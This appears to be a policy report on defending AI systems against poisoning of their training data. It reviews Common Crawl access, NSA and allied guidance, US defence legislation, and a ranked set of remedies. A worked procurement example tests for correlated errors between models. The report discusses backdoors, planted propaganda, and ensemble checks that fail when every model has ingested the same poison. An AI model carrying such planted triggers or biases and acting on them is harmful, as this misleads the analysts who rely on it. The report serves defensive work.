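Common Crawl's snapshots are free to download in any country, and Chinese developers use them. DeepSeek selected 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from Common Crawl for its DeepSeekMath model, according to its 2024 paper on the model. Some Chinese web corpora also draw on the archive, but this evidence doesn't show how much Common Crawl text goes into China's newest models.

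An archive that both sides can download gives neither an advantage in training data. Corrigan attributes DeepSeek's success to a more efficient method that the company had to develop under US economic controls, which suggests that a lack of web text hadn't held it back.

Equal access to Common Crawl only weakly deters a state from poisoning it. Planted text would also endanger the state's own developers, but the state would know which pages it planted and could give domestic companies a list of pages to remove. That list might leak. An authoritarian government also has an advantage unrelated to downloads, because it controls what people publish in its own language.

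A US government attempt to block Chinese access to the archive would achieve little, because copies of the old snapshots and the corpora made from them are already all over the world. New restrictions would mainly inconvenience researchers in allied countries, including some who look for planted text.

### What official guidance asks for

Two sets of government guidance deal with training data directly. The first is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and owners of national security systems.

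The agencies recommend that organisations:

- record where data came from and every later change, in a signed log that allows additions but no deletions;
- check cryptographic hashes whenever they download or move data;
- ask the developer of any outside model which sources it used;
- consider requiring a formal certificate that the training data contains no known compromised data.

The word "known" weakens that certificate, because a developer that never looked for compromised data could sign it truthfully. A buyer would learn more by asking what the developer searched for, how, and what it found.

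The guidance also quotes prices of $60 to about $1,000 for poisoning, but these are for split-view poisoning, which doesn't work against Common Crawl's snapshots.

For crawled data, which has no trusted original to check against, the agencies advise developers to rely on consensus, for example by trusting an image's caption only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker who controls one site, but it would do much less against the Pravda network, which runs about 150. It would also reject a true report that only one local newspaper had published. The agencies say an organisation that can't do the necessary checks should avoid crawled data until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Few buyers of a commercial model could follow that advice, because the developer has already chosen the training data.

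The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. This advice now looks weak because Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean text didn't raise the number of poisoned documents needed to create a simple backdoor.

The second document began as an Australian publication. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded it in March with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full text, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, lists questions for buyers to ask vendors, such as where their training data comes from and how they know that nobody has tampered with it. The agencies also advise buyers to obtain an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components that includes its data sources, and suggest writing audit rights and security duties into contracts.

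The agencies also write that joint reporting has "confirmed" that hostile actors are already poisoning training data. They are referring to the 2025 guidance, which explains how poisoning works and calls it a viable threat but describes no actual case. An analyst shouldn't count the two documents as independent evidence of an attack.

Both sets of guidance recommend ensembles, in which several models work on the same problem. The 2025 version assumes that malicious data may affect only some of the models, and the 2026 version proposes investigating any model whose output differs from the rest. Neither approach works if the same planted text has reached every model, because their outputs will agree.

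In an Atlantic Council brief, *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) explains why ordinary security rules aren't enough. Access controls and encryption keep intruders away from stored data, but they don't stop developers from collecting poisoned text along with everything else. Sherman recommends filters designed to detect poisoning and "Know Your Supplier" checks like the ones banks make on customers. The brief also warns policymakers against focusing on one kind of AI data at the expense of the others. That warning applies here because an agency that spent its whole budget on web text could neglect fine-tuning data, where an attacker needs to corrupt far less.

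These measures are all advisory. The 2026 guidance lets each organisation decide which measures to adopt, and the measures in the 2025 guidance are "recommended practical steps". California and the European Union have binding disclosure laws, but the summaries that developers publish under them are too general for a security assessment.

Congress is closer to acting on the security of AI systems than on the origin of their training data. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Section 234 of the December text sets up a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management" in AI systems (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal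 Year 2027*). Such tools usually find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can reach it. They would help the defence department protect its own files but wouldn't reveal which websites a vendor had crawled.

A separate bill looks more promising. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. A duty to report data sources would fit well among those requirements. It is unclear whether Congress will impose one, so for now a buyer who wants such a duty should write it into the contract.

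### Ranking the remedies

The remedies below are ranked by how much each would reduce the more serious risks for its cost, and by whether a single agency could start on it now.

| Rank | Remedy | Rough cost | Helps most with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Procurement questions | A few days of staff time | All four scenarios, modestly | Vendors can refuse or answer vaguely |
| 2 | Tests for correlated failure | A few hundred staff hours per purchase | Propaganda and ordinary shared errors | Won't reveal a backdoor without its trigger |
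| 3 | Confidential disclosure to government | A small secure office | Supplier compromise, and the response to any incident | The file becomes a target |
| 4 | Independent audits of snapshots | About $2 million a year for ten specialists at $200,000 each | Propaganda, planted text, altered archives | Doesn't cover private crawls |
| 5 | A second public crawl | Up to about $4 million a year at Common Crawl's size | Loss of access, altered archives | Collects much of the same planted text |

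Procurement questions come first because they take little effort to ask, even if the answers are often poor. The useful questions are specific, such as which snapshots, derived corpora, quality classifiers and scraping providers the developer used, and which other companies' models produced any synthetic text. If the developer refuses to answer, the buyer knows to rely on tests.

Testing the models together ranks second because it directly measures what the buyer cares about, whether the models make the same errors. It detects shared errors from any cause, even if the vendors disclose nothing about their data. The approval process still leaves some time for this testing, though less than before. PYMNTS reports that getting AI systems onto classified networks used to take 18 months or more and now reportedly takes less than three months.

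Confidential disclosure would let the government see what no single buyer can, such as three vendors using the same scraping company. It would matter most after an incident. If investigators found that someone had altered a provider's pages for six months, the government could identify the affected models within a day instead of asking every developer. The main objection is that detailed disclosure could help an attacker, which is the reason Google gives for its own silence. The office could reduce that danger by storing fingerprints of the documents instead of their text and by keeping each company's file separate.

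An independent audit would check each snapshot for tampering, known state media and new passages that appear on many unrelated sites at once. It would cover open models fully but frontier developers only in part. Its warnings would still help a developer that runs its own crawler, because both collections may contain the same hostile page.

A second crawl ranks last among the remedies because its benefit is limited. It would collect much of the same propaganda and planted text, and if the aim is only to survive the loss of Common Crawl's host, a mirror costs less and is ready sooner. A second crawl is still cheap by defence standards, at $4 million, which is Common Crawl's 2024 spending plus the price of storing an archive as large as the present one.

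Common Crawl has made its own case for federal support. In its *White House Briefing on Open Data's Role in Technology* (2024), the Common Crawl Foundation describes itself as "critical infrastructure" for AI and reports follow-up meetings with the managers of a national AI research programme. The Foundation had an obvious interest in this description, which is fair for open models but unproven for frontier developers. Public money for the archive is therefore easier to justify as research funding than as defence spending.

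### One purchase worked through

Suppose a defence intelligence office wants software to read 10,000 Russian-language news reports a month and mark whether each describes a ceasefire violation. It has chosen vendor A's model, which gets 5% of reports wrong. It now needs a second model to check the first, and a linguist will read every report on which the two disagree. Vendor B's model also gets 5% wrong, and vendor C's gets 7% wrong.

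The office first asks the vendors how they trained their models. All three used Common Crawl, so its use is no reason to prefer either checker. But B also discloses that it trained its model partly on A's output, which is a reason to expect B's model to make the same mistakes as A's.

Next the office tests the models on 2,500 reports that linguists have already labelled. At five minutes a report, labelling takes about 210 hours. The correlation between errors is 0.60 for A and B, and 0.30 for A and C. The joint-error formula gives the monthly results:

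| | A checked by B | A checked by C |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on which both models are wrong | 310 | 202 |
| A's errors that the check catches, out of 500 | 190 | 298 |
| Disagreements for a linguist to read | 380 | 796 |

C is the better checker although it makes more mistakes. It catches 108 more of A's errors each month, but the office has to read 416 more reports, which takes about 69 hours at ten minutes each. If the office chose B and spent those hours on a random sample of the reports on which A and B agreed, it would find only about 13 errors. In the test, A and B would share about 78 errors and A and C about 50, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

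So the office buys C's model as the checker. A's and C's models still share some errors, and an average correlation can hide a cluster of them on one subject. Suppose both models learned the same state-media phrases and wrongly clear 5% of the reports about one border region. Because the models agree on these reports, they wouldn't be flagged for a linguist. The office therefore has someone read 59 randomly chosen reports a month from that region on which the models agree, which gives a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly cleared report. A single error could be an ordinary mistake, but several favouring the same government would justify a closer look.

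The test can't rule out a backdoor, so the office limits what one could do. The software may mark reports but can't run commands or change files. If the office later wants an agent that acts on the results, it will have to judge the risk again.

The contract requires both vendors to disclose their data sources confidentially and to report any compromised source they find. It also lets the office keep the current versions until each update has passed the same test. The office keeps the test reports secret because a vendor that trained on them would get a misleadingly high score. The office should watch the correlation between A's and C's errors, which could rise if C also starts training on A's output. If it rises above about 0.49 while both error rates stay the same, C will catch fewer of A's errors than B did in the original test, and the office should look for another checker.
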